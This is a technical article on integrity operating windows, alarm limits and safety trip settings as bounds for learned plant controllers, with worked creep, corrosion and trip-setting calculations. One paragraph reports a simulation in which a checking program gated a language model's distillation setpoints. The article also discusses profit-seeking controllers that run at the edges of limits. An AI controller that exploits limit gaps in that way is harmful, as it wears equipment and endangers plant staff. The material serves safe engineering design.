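# Integrity operating windows, alarm limits and safety trip settings as outer limits for learned controllers

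## The limits that surround a process controller

A process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, heats, mixes, reacts and separates raw materials to make products. The people who run it keep hundreds of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels within limits, and they leave most of the minute-to-minute adjustment to automatic controllers. Engineers have begun to build some of these controllers with machine learning. A learned controller works inside limits that other people chose, often years earlier and for different purposes. Integrity operating windows (IOWs), described in the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API RP 584, protect equipment from damage. Alarm limits, covered by the standard ISA-18.2, give operators time to act. Trip settings, covered by the standard IEC 61511, are the values at which a safety system shuts the process down before a hazardous event.

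### Control loops and learned controllers

The basic unit of control is the loop. A sensor measures a variable, such as the pressure in a vessel, and a controller compares the measurement with a target, or setpoint, and moves a valve to reduce the difference, or error. Most loops in the chemical industry follow a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, in which the valve position depends on a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that this simple rule works because most plants run close to a steady state, where a linear model is accurate enough. Loops can also be connected in a cascade, where the output of one controller becomes the setpoint of another. For example, a reactor's temperature controller might set the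 target for the flow of cooling water.

These loops, the operators' displays and the ordinary automatic sequences make up the basic process control system (BPCS). EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines a BPCS in *Basic Process Control System* as a system that runs the process in the desired manner but performs no safety function with a claimed safety integrity level of 1 or more. Level 1 is the lowest of the four levels in the safety standards.

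Those functions belong to the safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves. The SIS acts only when a measurement reaches a trip setting, and then it automatically brings the process to a safe state, for example by closing the feed valve. Plants normally keep the SIS separate from the BPCS. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists five reasons for this, the first being that one fault could disable both systems. Another is that engineers change the BPCS far more often than the SIS, and separation leaves them free to do so. Retraining a learned controller every few months would make those changes even more frequent. The degree of separation varies. Some plants use unconnected hardware from different suppliers, many newer ones connect the two systems through a common network, and a few run both in one logic unit, where independence is harder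 to demonstrate.

A PID rule contains a target but no limits on the process. Model predictive control (MPC), a common step up from PID, adds limits. At every cycle, an MPC program uses an explicit model to predict the process some way ahead, searches for the sequence of moves that minimizes an objective function while keeping the predicted values within their constraints, applies the first move and starts again. An engineer can inspect and change each constraint in the configuration.

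In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program adjusts its decision rule (the policy) to improve its total score. It learns by trying actions, in a simulator or on the plant, or from recorded plant data. The trained policy usually computes actions directly from measurements, without searching through predicted futures. Limits often enter only as penalties during training, so testing is needed to find out how well the finished policy keeps within them. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) express the requirement as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the process is inside its permitted region at each step, where δ is the risk that the designer accepts. They note that the standard framework for constrained learning typically satisfies constraints only in expectation, which they consider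 insufficient for most engineering systems. A policy can have a low average violation and still break a limit badly on a few runs.

Bloor and colleagues think that in well-understood plants, reinforcement learning suits the layer above the control loops, where it would choose targets and leave stability to proven controllers. They also found a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. The British safety regulator, HSE, advises treating any learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and assessing its risks accordingly. That guidance dates from when parts of the safety standard IEC 61508 were still drafts, but nothing in the survey by Bloor and colleagues suggests the advice is out of date.

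### One pressure, from the inside out

The example is a vessel that holds gas at a normal pressure of 7 bar. The values in the table are invented for illustration, and the owners vary from company to company.

| Limit | Value (bar) | Who usually sets it | What happens there | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller envelope, upper edge | 7.5 | Control engineers | A clamp cuts off the controller's target | Within one control cycle, from under a second to minutes |
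| Alarm limit | 8.2 | Operations staff and alarm engineers | An operator hears the alarm and must respond | Minutes |
| Trip setting | 9.0 | Process safety engineers | The SIS closes the feed valve | Usually seconds |
| Safe operating limit | 9.5 | Process and equipment engineers | No device acts, but the vessel now counts as unsafe to operate | Not applicable |
| Relief valve setting | 10.0 | Relief system engineers, under the pressure vessel code | The valve opens and vents gas | At once, by the force of the gas |
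| Design limit (maximum allowable working pressure) | 10.0 | Vessel designer | The vessel starts to use up its reserve of strength | Depends on the excess |

The controller envelope is the range of process values and targets within which the learned controller may operate. Engineers enforce the limits on targets with clamps, which are configured maximums and minimums. A clamp at 7.5 bar prevents the controller from setting a target of 7.6 bar, but the pressure can still reach 7.6 bar if someone closes an outlet valve downstream. Risk analysts also give clamps little credit as protection because they are part of the basic process control system (BPCS).

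At 8.2 bar an alarm sounds and an operator has to deal with the problem. HSE does not normally class alarms as safety systems, but values them because they reduce how often the safety systems have to act. At 9.0 bar the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips the process. HSE also advises that trips should not reset themselves without good justification, so production stops until people restore it. If a learned controller lets the pressure get this high, the lost production costs its owner money even if every protection works.

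The relief valve, in its common spring-loaded form, needs no software or electricity. Engineers normally set it at the maximum allowable working pressure, so the last two rows of the table share a value. This practice is described in PetroWiki's *Relief valves and relief systems*, an engineering reference that cites code editions of 2000 and 2001. The California Department of Industrial Relations instructs its inspectors that the setting of a single device cannot exceed that pressure. The pressure can keep rising while the valve discharges. The code allows 10% above the maximum for a single valve and 16% for several, so this vessel might briefly reach 11 bar. According to PetroWiki, leakage becomes more likely as the operating pressure approaches the setting. Operators therefore have a practical reason to stay well below 10 bar even when nothing is wrong.

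Equipment connected to the vessel can tighten its limit. The Louisiana Law Blog, written for companies subject to the safety rules, gives the example of a vessel rated at 250 psi connected to one rated at 275 psi. Each vessel's safe upper limit is somewhat below its rating, but when the two are connected, the lower-rated vessel's limit may apply to both.

The time each gap between limits allows depends on how fast the pressure rises. The alarm and the trip are 0.8 bar apart. If a slow fault raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has eight minutes to respond after the alarm. A blocked outlet that raises it by 0.8 bar a minute leaves only one minute, which may be too short to prevent the trip.

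### Why the order needs checking

The pressure vessel code fixes only one of the steps in the table, by requiring the relief valve to open at or below the vessel's rating. Engineers derive the others from a design rule, working inward. The trip must come early enough for the valves to close before the pressure passes the safe operating limit. The alarm must come early enough for an operator to prevent the trip, and the controller envelope must end early enough that ordinary disturbances do not set off the alarm. HSE says a safety system needs adequate margins between normal limits, safe limits and system settings to perform, but gives no figure for them.

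Practitioners do not fully agree on the inner steps. Chris Stearns of the control company Honeywell, in Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning* (2012), argues that operating limits and alarm limits should in principle match. The process safety consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson, in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, warn against treating alarm settings as operating limits, because plants choose many alarm settings for quality or operability. They describe a normal zone (100–120°C in their example), then a response zone in which operators or the control system bring the process back, then the safe limit. There may be a buffer between the safe limit and the point where the worst consequences become possible, but often there is none.

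None of the three standards could guarantee the whole order, because each deals with a different danger. IEC 61511 starts from a hazardous event, and ISA-18.2 from an action that an operator must take. API RP 584 starts from damage, which takes time, so an IOW is a limit beyond which equipment may be damaged if operation stays there for a stated period. An IOW limit can therefore fall on either side of an alarm. Suppose that the tubes of a furnace lose life slowly above 540°C, while the alarm, set to catch a burner fault, stands at 560°C. The furnace could run at 550°C for months without an alarm and wear out early. In the gas vessel, the outermost IOW limit on pressure might coincide with the safe operating limit, far outside the alarm. *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows*, a presentation by the Canadian energy company Inter Pipeline, equates the most severe kind of IOW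 limit with the safe operating limit and lists agreement on the terms among the company's unsolved problems.

A learned controller therefore cannot take its limits from one list. For each variable, the upper edge of the controller's envelope must lie below the lowest upper limit (IOW, alarm, trip or safe operating limit), and the lower edge must lie above the highest lower limit. The governing limit is the IOW at 540°C in the furnace and the alarm at 8.2 bar in the vessel.

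*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows in simulation why an operating target needs some margin from the safety limits. A language model proposed new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each proposal took effect, a checking program ran a copy of the column 30 minutes ahead and blocked the proposal if the copy broke any of nine constraints. Over 250 test combinations, the program stepped in 590 times. In 534 of those cases, the cause was that the required purity sat exactly on a safety limit, which left even a well-behaved controller no room. Earlier, rounding errors of about one part in a hundred million had registered as violations at the start of a run, and Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance. This is one simulated column, but the difficulty does not depend on distillation or on language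 models. If the best operating point lies on a limit, the plant has to move the point or the limit, or accept constant interventions.

### Keeping the limits consistent

In the United States, the federal process safety rule (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*) requires employers to document "safe upper and lower limits" for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, and to evaluate the consequences of exceeding those limits in either direction. The rule applies to processes with threshold quantities of listed chemicals and, with some exceptions, to those with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. Operating procedures must separately cover operating limits and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation. The rule does not prescribe the values of these limits or the distances between them. It does require a written procedure for managing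 changes to process technology, equipment and procedures, which must address each change's technical basis and effect on safety. Widening a learned controller's envelope beyond the documented operating limits would very likely count as such a change.

Compliance is inconsistent. Klein and Thompson report that auditors still find plants with a single set of limits that could be either kind, and plants that cite only their alarm, interlock and relief valve settings. Anyone who configures a learned controller from such records may base its envelope on a limit that was chosen for product quality.

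Keeping all these limits accurate and consistent is called boundary management. Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a 2026 paper from a maker of control systems, describes how a single variable can have several boundaries, each with its own owner, range and conditions. Pressure alone may be subject to a vessel rating, a pump limit and a product specification. Different computer applications store their own copies of the boundaries, and the copies become inconsistent over time. The correct values also change, for reasons that include ageing catalyst and fouled equipment, according to PAS's *inBound* (2012), a software vendor's presentation. The usual remedy is a central repository that ranks the boundaries, so that software can flag any pair in the wrong order. These accounts all come from firms that sell such software, which is a reason to discount their claims about benefits, but their description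 of the problem agrees with what the auditors found.

A learned controller adds at least one more copy of a limit, in its clamps, and often another in its training penalties. An engineer can correct a clamp in minutes, but a policy trained with the old value may keep driving the process towards that value until someone retrains it.

PAS and Stearns both give an alarm set beyond its trip as an example of a fault. Suppose operators of the gas vessel tire of a nuisance alarm and raise it from 8.2 to 9.2 bar, while the trip stays at 9.0. The plant would then shut down before the alarm sounded. Emerson calls the band between alarm and trip the safety margin and warns that a high alarm setting narrows it; here the margin is negative. If the learned controller's upper limit follows a rule such as "0.7 bar below the alarm", that limit rises from 7.5 to 8.5 bar, and the controller may run half a bar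 from a shutdown with no alarm in between.

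## Integrity operating windows: limits set by equipment damage

The pipes, vessels and furnace tubes of a process plant wear out at a rate that depends on how operators run the plant. Acids thin the walls, hot metal slowly stretches, and repeated heating and cooling starts cracks. Integrity operating windows (IOWs) limit the process variables that drive this damage. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published its recommended practice on IOWs, RP 584, in May 2014 and a second edition in December 2021. The second edition, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), states in its scope that the purpose is to minimize unexpected degradation that could lead to loss of containment, meaning a leak or rupture.

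The word "unexpected" matters because a plant can stay inside every window and still corrode. *Integration Of Integrity Operating Windows Into Process Safety Management*, from the engineering consultancy Becht, points out that damage inside the limits should be predictable but not necessarily slow. Inspectors use the predicted rate to decide when to open a vessel or replace a tube. An IOW therefore depends on an assumption about how the plant will run inside the limit, and a learned controller can make that assumption false without crossing the limit.

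RP 584 does not cover product quality, and IOWs typically do not address the design pressure and temperature of vessels. RP 584 also excludes some damage from short upsets, such as chloride cracking of stainless steel during start-up, which plants prevent by draining and drying the equipment beforehand. An engineer who copies every IOW into a learned controller's envelope still has to add the design limits from other documents and decide whether the controller may run during start-up.

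### From damage mechanism to limit

Davis's *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* divides the work into eight steps. Specialists in corrosion, materials and the process first list the ways each stream could damage the metal that contains it. They then judge how likely and how serious each failure would be, check which readings and alarms would show that a variable had passed its limit, and assign the limit to one of three levels. Next they write down the response, train the staff, connect the limits to the plant's maintenance and data systems, and later recheck that each limit works without false alarms.

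One example is the top of a crude distillation tower, the column in which a refinery first separates its crude oil. The vapour leaving the tower carries hydrogen chloride. As the vapour cools, the first drops of water to condense absorb the hydrogen chloride and become acidic enough to corrode steel quickly. Wall thickness changes too slowly to guide an operator, so the team sets the limit on the pH of the condensed water, which operators can measure and correct. The metallurgical engineer Jerold Danis, writing in the chemical engineering magazine CEP (2020), suggests that an operator might respond to a low pH by confirming that the neutralizer pump is working, injecting more neutralizer, or adding wash water.

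### The three levels

RP 584 sorts limits by how quickly damage occurs after a variable crosses them. The times below come from Becht, the examples from CEP and the responses mostly from Davis.

| Level | Time for damage to matter | Example in a crude distillation unit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | Acidic water at the top of the tower | An alarm sounds and an operator acts at once |
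| Standard | Weeks to months, or one run between major shutdowns | More sulfur in the feed, where temperatures exceed 260°C | Operators and a reliability engineer receive an alert and correct the variable within a stated time |
| Informational | Long term | Nitrogen in the feed | Engineers follow the trend and may change the inspection plan |

Above about 260°C, sulfur compounds corrode steel, and more sulfur in the feed can speed up the corrosion, but engineers usually have time to plan a response. Nitrogen in the feed forms ammonia, which combines with chlorides into salts that can pit the metal. Operators cannot readily control the nitrogen content, so the plant only tracks it.

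Companies use other names for these levels. Davis lists "safe operating limit" for critical limits, "key operating limit" or "reliability limit" for standard ones, and "corrosion control limit" for informational ones. An engineer who searches a plant's records only for RP 584's terms may miss limits that a controller should stay within.

A standard limit combines a value with a time allowed for response. ALPEMA, an association of exchanger makers, gives both in its March 2025 table, *Integrity Operating Window (IOW) for Brazed Aluminium Plate Fin Heat Exchangers*. During steady operation, the temperature near the nozzles should change by less than 1°C a minute, and operators have 30 minutes outside that limit before they must respond. If the pressure drop exceeds twice its allowable value, an engineer has a week to respond. ALPEMA classes all these limits as standard but concedes that they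 arguably fall between standard and critical.

The limit on the rate of temperature change guards against fatigue, in which repeated stress eventually cracks the metal. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles this takes. Clamping the target's value doesn't protect against fatigue, because a learned controller could switch between two permitted temperatures every few minutes and break the rate limit each time. The controller needs a separate limit on how fast it may move a target, and someone has to count the cycles as well. One of ALPEMA's listed responses is to "tune controllers", which for a learned policy may mean retraining.

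### How a controller can use up life inside the limit

The time attached to a standard limit reflects how operators have traditionally run plants. They keep some distance from the limit, occasionally drift over it, and come back. A controller that maximizes profit can often earn more by holding the variable just inside the limit all year. This never triggers a response, but it may damage the equipment more than the operators did.

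Furnace tubes are a good example of this because engineers have a formula for how long they last. Hot metal under load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and eventually ruptures. The Hendrix Group's *Integrity Operating Windows (IOW)* uses as its introductory example a furnace tube designed for 775°F (413°C), which would have a shorter service life at 800°F (427°C). The limit for creep is a point on a smooth curve, so the tube also loses life below the limit, but more slowly.

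The Larson-Miller formula describes the curve:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the metal temperature in kelvin, t is the time to rupture in hours, and C is a constant for the material, often taken as 20. P depends on the stress in the metal. If the pressure and wall thickness stay the same, so does P, and a higher T means a smaller t. *Creep life assessment of an overheated 9Cr-1Mo steel tube* (Mazaheri, Djavanroodi and Nikbin, 2010) applied the method to a steel that furnace builders commonly use.

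As in the previous section's furnace example, suppose the IOW limit is 540°C and a tube held there would last 100,000 hours. Then P = 813.15 × (20 + 5) = 20,329. At 525°C, or 798.15 K, log₁₀ t is 20,329 / 798.15 − 20 = 5.47, so the tube would last about 295,000 hours. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Steady metal temperature | Time to rupture (hours) | Life used in one year |
|---|---|---|
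| 525°C | 295,000 | 3.0% |
| 538°C | 115,000 | 7.6% |
| 540°C (IOW limit) | 100,000 | 8.8% |
| 550°C | 50,000 | 17.6% |

When the temperature varies, engineers commonly add up the fractions of life used at each temperature. If operators hold the tube at 525°C but let it reach 550°C for a total of 100 hours a year, the normal hours use 2.9% of its life and the excursions use 0.2%, for a total of 3.1% a year. A learned controller that holds the tube at 538°C without any excursions uses 7.6% a year, about two and a half times as much. Over a five-year run, the tube loses 38% of its life under the controller and 16% under the operators.

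The ratio depends on the material. With C = 15.6, a value that engineers have used for carbon steel, a tube lasts 2.2 times as long at 525°C as at 538°C, compared with 2.6 times for C = 20. The calculation assumes constant stress, although corrosion thins the wall of a real tube and raises the stress. It also assumes that the temperature reading is accurate. If the sensor reads 5°C low, a tube that appears to be at 538°C is at 543°C, and its life falls from 115,000 hours to 81,000.

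Many heater tubes can run past their design life. Rao, Singh and Bhattacharya (2024), in *Creep Damage Analysis of Delayed Coker Unit (DCU) Heater Tubes*, give 100,000 hours as the typical design period for tubes of one common steel and add that service life may vary greatly with operating conditions. *Remaining Life Assessment of 9Cr-1Mo Steel Radiant Heater Tube* describes a tube that had run for 166,500 hours, with a surface temperature of 600–630°C, when the plant removed it for testing. In E2G's *Case Study*, a refinery's operations team asked an engineering firm whether it could run its tubes hotter to use the remaining margin.

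Running close to a limit can be reasonable. Lindblade, Ray and colleagues, at ExxonMobil, describe a tool that shows operators how fast they are using up creep life as they change the firing rate. If the tubes would wear out between the next two major shutdowns, planners can raise the temperature target and replace the tubes at the first shutdown, or lower it so that the tubes last until the second. Similarly, Becht describes an operator who raises the tube temperature limit for the last six months before replacement, after a formal review. In both cases somebody compares the extra production with the cost of the tubes. A controller whose reward includes production but not tube life will choose the higher temperature without making that comparison.

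### Variables that a clamp does not cover

A clamp can act only on a value that the control system has. Many of the variables that matter most for corrosion are compositions, and a technician has to take a sample to measure them. CEP describes weekly sampling as normal for some IOW variables and daily sampling for others. ALPEMA's table calls for monthly checks that the fluid does not corrode aluminium. A learned controller that acts once a minute makes about 10,000 moves between weekly samples.

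Suppose a refinery switches to a crude with twice the sulfur on a Monday, and the laboratory takes its next sample on Friday. For those four days, the controller can raise the furnace outlet temperature within its clamp to recover more product, without breaking any limit it can read. The pipes downstream, already above 260°C, corrode at a higher rate than the one used in the inspection plan.

*Integrated Application of Dynamic Risk-Based Inspection and Integrity Operating Windows* (2024) describes a crude distillation unit in China where engineers examined more than 900 variables and chose 58 stream variables to monitor for corrosion. Of these, 46 described the composition of the fluids and 12 were process readings such as temperature and flow. A clamp in the control system could cover the 12 process readings directly. The software read both kinds of data once a day, which is frequent for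 inspection but very infrequent for control.

Composition limits also depend on a baseline that may become invalid when a learned controller takes over. Some refiners take at least 12 samples to learn what is normal for a variable, according to CEP, and a plant may sample less often after two or more years of stable results. Both the baseline and the reduced frequency are based on how the unit behaved under human operators, so the cautious choice is to collect a new baseline after the change. At three samples a week, the accelerated schedule that CEP suggests for new windows, 12 samples take four weeks.

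### Combinations that separate limits allow

Some damage depends on several variables together. Hydrogen sulfide and ammonia, which form from the sulfur and nitrogen in the feed, combine into ammonium bisulfide. This salt dissolves in water and makes it corrosive. Little of it forms when there is plenty of hydrogen sulfide but almost no ammonia, so a limit on either gas alone is a poor guide to corrosion. Chemical Processing's *Refineries* says that high levels of both gases can cause excessive corrosion at the tops of sour-water strippers, which clean contaminated water, and that cyanides can make it worse.

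Water speed also matters, because fast flow strips away the film of corrosion products that partly protects the steel. Suppose a cooler downstream of a reactor has separate upper limits of 8% ammonium bisulfide in the water and a velocity of 6 metres a second, but corrosion stays acceptable only while the percentage multiplied by the velocity is 30 or less. The values and the multiplication rule are invented for illustration.

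| Operating point | Ammonium bisulfide (limit 8%) | Velocity (limit 6 m/s) | Product (acceptable up to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, clean feed at high throughput | 4.0% | 5.8 m/s | 23 |
| Operators, dirty feed at low throughput | 7.5% | 3.8 m/s | 29 |
| Optimizer, dirty feed at high throughput | 7.8% | 5.9 m/s | 46 |

The third point satisfies both separate limits but exceeds the joint limit by half. The separate limits may have worked for years because operators slowed the unit down when the feed was dirty, or added wash water when they ran it at a high rate, and nobody needed to write that habit down as a limit. An engineer who then sees little corrosion in the record, with both variables inside their windows, could easily conclude that the two limits are sufficient.

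An optimizer can increase profit by moving toward the untested corner. Higher throughput earns more money but raises the velocity, and using less wash water saves treatment costs but raises the concentration. If profit rises steadily in both directions, the most profitable point within the two limits is the corner where velocity and concentration are both at their maximum. A controller that maximizes profit would therefore go to the unacceptable region, even though that region is only about 8% of the area inside the limits in this example and a controller that chose points at random would seldom enter it.

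Learning makes the problem harder to notice. If engineers train the controller in a simulator without a corrosion model, its score does not distinguish the corner from any other profitable point. If they train it on plant records, which contain little or no data from the corner, it has to extrapolate what happens there. Model predictive control also tends to run at its constraints, and in both cases somebody has to include the combination in the limits.

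PPCL's *Operator Alarms*, from a company that sells software for this purpose, makes the same geometrical point about alarms. Plants treat the limits on different variables as independent, but separate limits form a box around the true operating region, which has a more complicated shape. The box has more corners when a controller moves more variables. PPCL offers no measured results for its claim that better-shaped limits improve operation, but the geometry does not depend on that claim.

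### Weaknesses of IOW programs

Even without a learned controller, many plants struggle to use their windows. Pinnacle's *3 Key Elements for Effectively Managing Integrity Operating Windows (IOWs)* (2019) says that the science of choosing limits is well established, but that most facilities have trouble getting value from the limits afterwards. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, reports that some sites do not fully understand what IOWs are for, and that plants often define the windows without setting up a full program to manage them. Reynolds (2020), in *Potholes on the Road to IOW Implementation*, describes pitfalls in creating, introducing and maintaining them. These are consultants' impressions, not survey results, but API added an annex on barriers to implementation in the second edition. API's *Standards Plan* now lists a third edition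 in development.

A single unit produces so much IOW data that CEP recommends notifying people about critical and standard variables only when they leave their limits. This exception reporting is sensible for a unit that operators run, but it is a weakness with a learned controller, which can hold a variable just inside its limit without triggering a notification. CEP also recommends reviewing all IOWs at least once a quarter, partly to find variables that are approaching their limits. If people relied on exception reports between reviews, the furnace tube at 538°C could go unnoticed for up to three months, or longer if a review is missed.

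A later inspection may not reveal what caused the damage. According to Becht, most risk-based inspection programs, which direct inspectors to the equipment with the highest risk, use fixed corrosion rates. *Preventing Refinery Corrosion by Process Monitoring, Predictive Analysis* (Materials Performance, 2020) says the assumption of a constant rate is often incorrect, and that inspectors who find extra wall loss cannot tell when it happened. If a controller went into service halfway between two inspections, the thickness readings alone could not show how much of the damage occurred under the controller and how much under the operators.

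### Remedies, and what they would do for a learned controller

Plants can compensate for slow sampling by inferring corrosion from measurements they already take. Honeywell software described in Materials Performance converts live temperatures, pressures and flows into corrosion rates. Its developers built the models from tightly controlled laboratory experiments at many operating points, extending well beyond the normal range. That wider range is valuable for a learned controller, because a model fitted only to plant data would be least reliable under the conditions that operators avoided.

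Donepudi, Wicmandy and Pathak (2025), of the engineering company KBC, recommend a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant, for the tops of crude towers. The version in PTQ (2025) calculates the temperature at which the first acidic water condenses, the pH of that water, and the temperature at which salts begin to crystallize. Because each result combines several measurements into one number, engineers could give a controller a single constraint, such as staying 10°C above the salting temperature, instead of separate limits on pressure, chlorides and ammonia.

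Inferred values can be outdated or wrong. KBC's twin uses laboratory analyses and chloride content among its inputs, so a result that updates every minute may still depend on last week's sample. Model errors also matter more once a controller optimizes against the model. If the model underestimates corrosion in a profitable operating region, the controller will tend to run there. The Chinese study found that the calculated risk for one pipe rose and fell with the sulfur content of the stream. Because sulfur was an input to the calculation, this match shows that sulfur dominated the result, but it is weak evidence that the pipe corroded at the calculated rate. Wall-thickness readings provide a better check, and the Chinese system includes 455 monitoring points for them.

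A joint limit is simpler than a full simulation, but it works only for combinations that engineers already understand. In the cooler example, the control system could recalculate the concentration limit every cycle as 30 divided by the velocity, up to the original maximum of 8%. At 5.9 metres a second, the limit falls to 5.1%. The controller then has to slow the unit or add wash water, as the operators used to do. The limit is only as reliable as the plant's measurement or estimate of the concentration.

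Many standard limits allow operation outside them for a stated time, which a counter of hours above the limit can enforce. In the furnace example, however, that counter would record 100 hours for the operators and zero for the controller, which did more damage. A damage counter of the kind that Lindblade and colleagues describe avoids this problem because it counts life used on both sides of the limit. Engineers could give the controller a yearly allowance of tube life and reduce its maximum temperature if it uses the allowance too fast. For a mechanism without an accepted life formula, a rough substitute would be a record of hours spent within a few degrees of the limit.

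The easiest remedy is to review the windows before anyone switches the controller on. Becht recommends checking every change in procedures or operating modes against the existing IOWs, and describes how a change of feedstock might turn an informational limit into a standard one. A learned controller should get at least the same check. Its developers can simulate it across the expected feeds and show the corrosion engineers how long it operates under different conditions, including which variables it holds near their limits at the same time. The engineers can then compare those results with the conditions in the inspection plan and mark the combinations they have no experience with.

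The existing guidance for furnace tubes from Inspectioneering, a journal on equipment integrity, is to repeat the remaining-life assessment whenever temperature readings consistently approach or exceed the limits. A controller designed to run at 538°C under a 540°C limit meets that condition from its first day. The owner could accept the faster wear and inspect the tubes sooner. Otherwise, the owner would have to lower the controller's maximum to about 526°C. Running steadily at that temperature for a year would use 3.1% of tube life, the same as under the operators.

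## Safety trip settings and the time they need

Corrosion and creep damage equipment over hours to years. A safety trip guards against events that can follow a failure within minutes or seconds, so its setting depends mainly on how fast the process changes and how fast the safety equipment can stop it.

Each protective action of the safety instrumented system (SIS), such as closing the feed valve when the pressure in a vessel reaches 9.0 bar, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). The governing standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The set that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. A committee is working on the next edition.

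### Working inward from the hazard

Under IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), engineers first assess hazards and risks, describing each hazardous event and its causes. They then decide which events need a safety instrumented function (SIF) and write a safety requirements specification that covers the safe state of the process, the trip point, measurement accuracy and the required response time.

The standard has no formula for the trip point. The guidance to the 2003 edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), places the trip point outside the normal operating range and below the value that creates the hazard, allowing for the system's response and measurement accuracy. The 2016 requirements are consistent with that advice.

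The allowance is easy to forget. In one example in the 2003 guidance, the safety function is to keep a vessel from exceeding 100 bar, and the SIF closes a valve within 5 seconds of the pressure reaching 100 bar. If the pressure were rising by 0.1 bar a second, it could reach 100.5 bar before the valve closed.

### The time available

Process safety time is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the SIF does not act. The gas vessel normally runs at 7 bar, and the hazardous event in this calculation is the pressure passing the safe operating limit of 9.5 bar. If the outlet becomes blocked while the feed valve is fully open, and the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a second, it reaches 9.5 bar after 125 seconds, which is the process safety time.

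The SIF can use only 25 of those 125 seconds, because the pressure takes the first 100 to reach the trip setting of 9.0 bar. If a learned controller had been holding the vessel at 7.5 bar, the top of its envelope, the process safety time would fall to 100 seconds. The SIF would still have 25 seconds, but the operator would have 25 seconds less before the trip.

Engineers do not use the term "process safety time" consistently. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts it from the trip point, because the exact start of the original failure may be unknown. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, said in January 2025 that the next edition would introduce a separate term, "maximum equipment response time", for this shorter interval. The difference matters because a designer given the figure of 125 seconds for the gas vessel might buy a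 valve that takes a minute to close.

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery steam system in which sprayed water cools the steam. If the water fails, the steam reaches the trip setting after 44 seconds. The pipe wall heats more slowly and reaches its limit after 6 minutes and 56 seconds. The designers chose a delay of 5 minutes before the trip acts, which leaves 1 minute and 12 seconds for the SIF. The delay lets a short upset pass without a shutdown, but it takes up 72% of the process safety time.

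### Adding up the response time

The response time runs from when the true pressure reaches the trip setting to when the pressure stops rising. These allowances for the gas vessel are illustrative.

| Part of the response | Time (seconds) | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 1 | The transmitter measures and updates its signal |
| Filter | 2 | Smoothing removes noise but makes the reading lag |
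| Logic | 1 | The safety controller reads the signal and runs its program |
| Valve | 12 | A 12-inch valve has to travel from open to closed |
| Process | 4 | Gas already in the pipe continues to enter the vessel |
| Total | 20 | |

The valve normally accounts for most of the response time of a safety instrumented function (SIF). Marszal's rule of thumb is one second for each inch of valve size, while transmitters and logic typically need 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each. Kenexis usually starts with a general requirement of 10 seconds, with 1 for the sensor, 1 for the logic and 8 for the valve. It then checks each SIF for exceptions, such as a 30-inch valve that may need 30 seconds. Marszal wants the time stated for each component, because a valve supplier cannot do much with a total for the whole SIF.

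Filters and slow sensors are easier to overlook. When a reading rises steadily, a simple filter with a time constant of 2 seconds makes it trail the true value by about 2 seconds. Temperature sensors can be much slower because they sit inside a metal sleeve, the thermowell, that has to warm up first. If a reactor heats up by 0.5°C a second and the thermowell has a time constant of 20 seconds, the reading trails by about 10°C. Marszal starts timing when the thermowell reaches the trip temperature, while the table above includes sensor lag in the response. Either method works if the engineer counts the lag exactly once.

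Equipment also slows down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb is to keep the response time below half the time between the trip point and the hazard. Dearden calls this rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and how long it will be in service. Over ten years, the rule allows for a slowdown of about 7% a year. Dearden suggests 2% a year for valves in clean service and 7% as a starting value for those likely to foul, but offers these figures only in the absence of better ones.

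On those assumptions, a valve that must still close in 12 seconds after ten years has to close in 9.8 seconds when new in clean service, or 6 seconds in fouling service. Technicians can time the valve during its periodic tests and replace the assumed figure with a measured one.

### Calculating the setting

The trip setting follows from the hazard value and the three allowances:

Trip setting = hazard value − (fastest credible rate of rise × total response time) − measurement uncertainty

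For the gas vessel, with 0.1 bar for calibration error and drift:

9.5 − (0.02 × 20) − 0.1 = 9.0 bar

For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the engineer adds the allowances instead. The formula is slightly cautious because it assumes the pressure rises at full speed until the valve has closed, although the flow falls as the valve moves. It has no other safety margin. The rule of thumb that halves the available time would put the trip at 8.7 bar or lower, only half a bar above the alarm.

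The rate of rise is the term a learned controller is most likely to affect. One of PTQ's design rules is that a SIF must work without any credit for favourable control action. The designer of the vessel's trip therefore cannot assume that the controller will close the feed valve as the pressure rises, and must allow for the possibility that it is opening the valve.

Suppose the original engineers considered a blocked outlet only with the feed valve at its usual opening, where the pressure rises by 0.8 bar a minute. The formula would then have given a setting of 9.13 bar. If a learned controller runs the feed valve fully open and the outlet blocks, the pressure rises by 1.2 bar a minute and could peak at 9.63 bar, above the safe operating limit, even though the trip works as specified. Before the controller goes into service, someone has to recalculate the fastest rise for every valve position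 it can command, including those that operators never used.

### Safety integrity levels and rare demands

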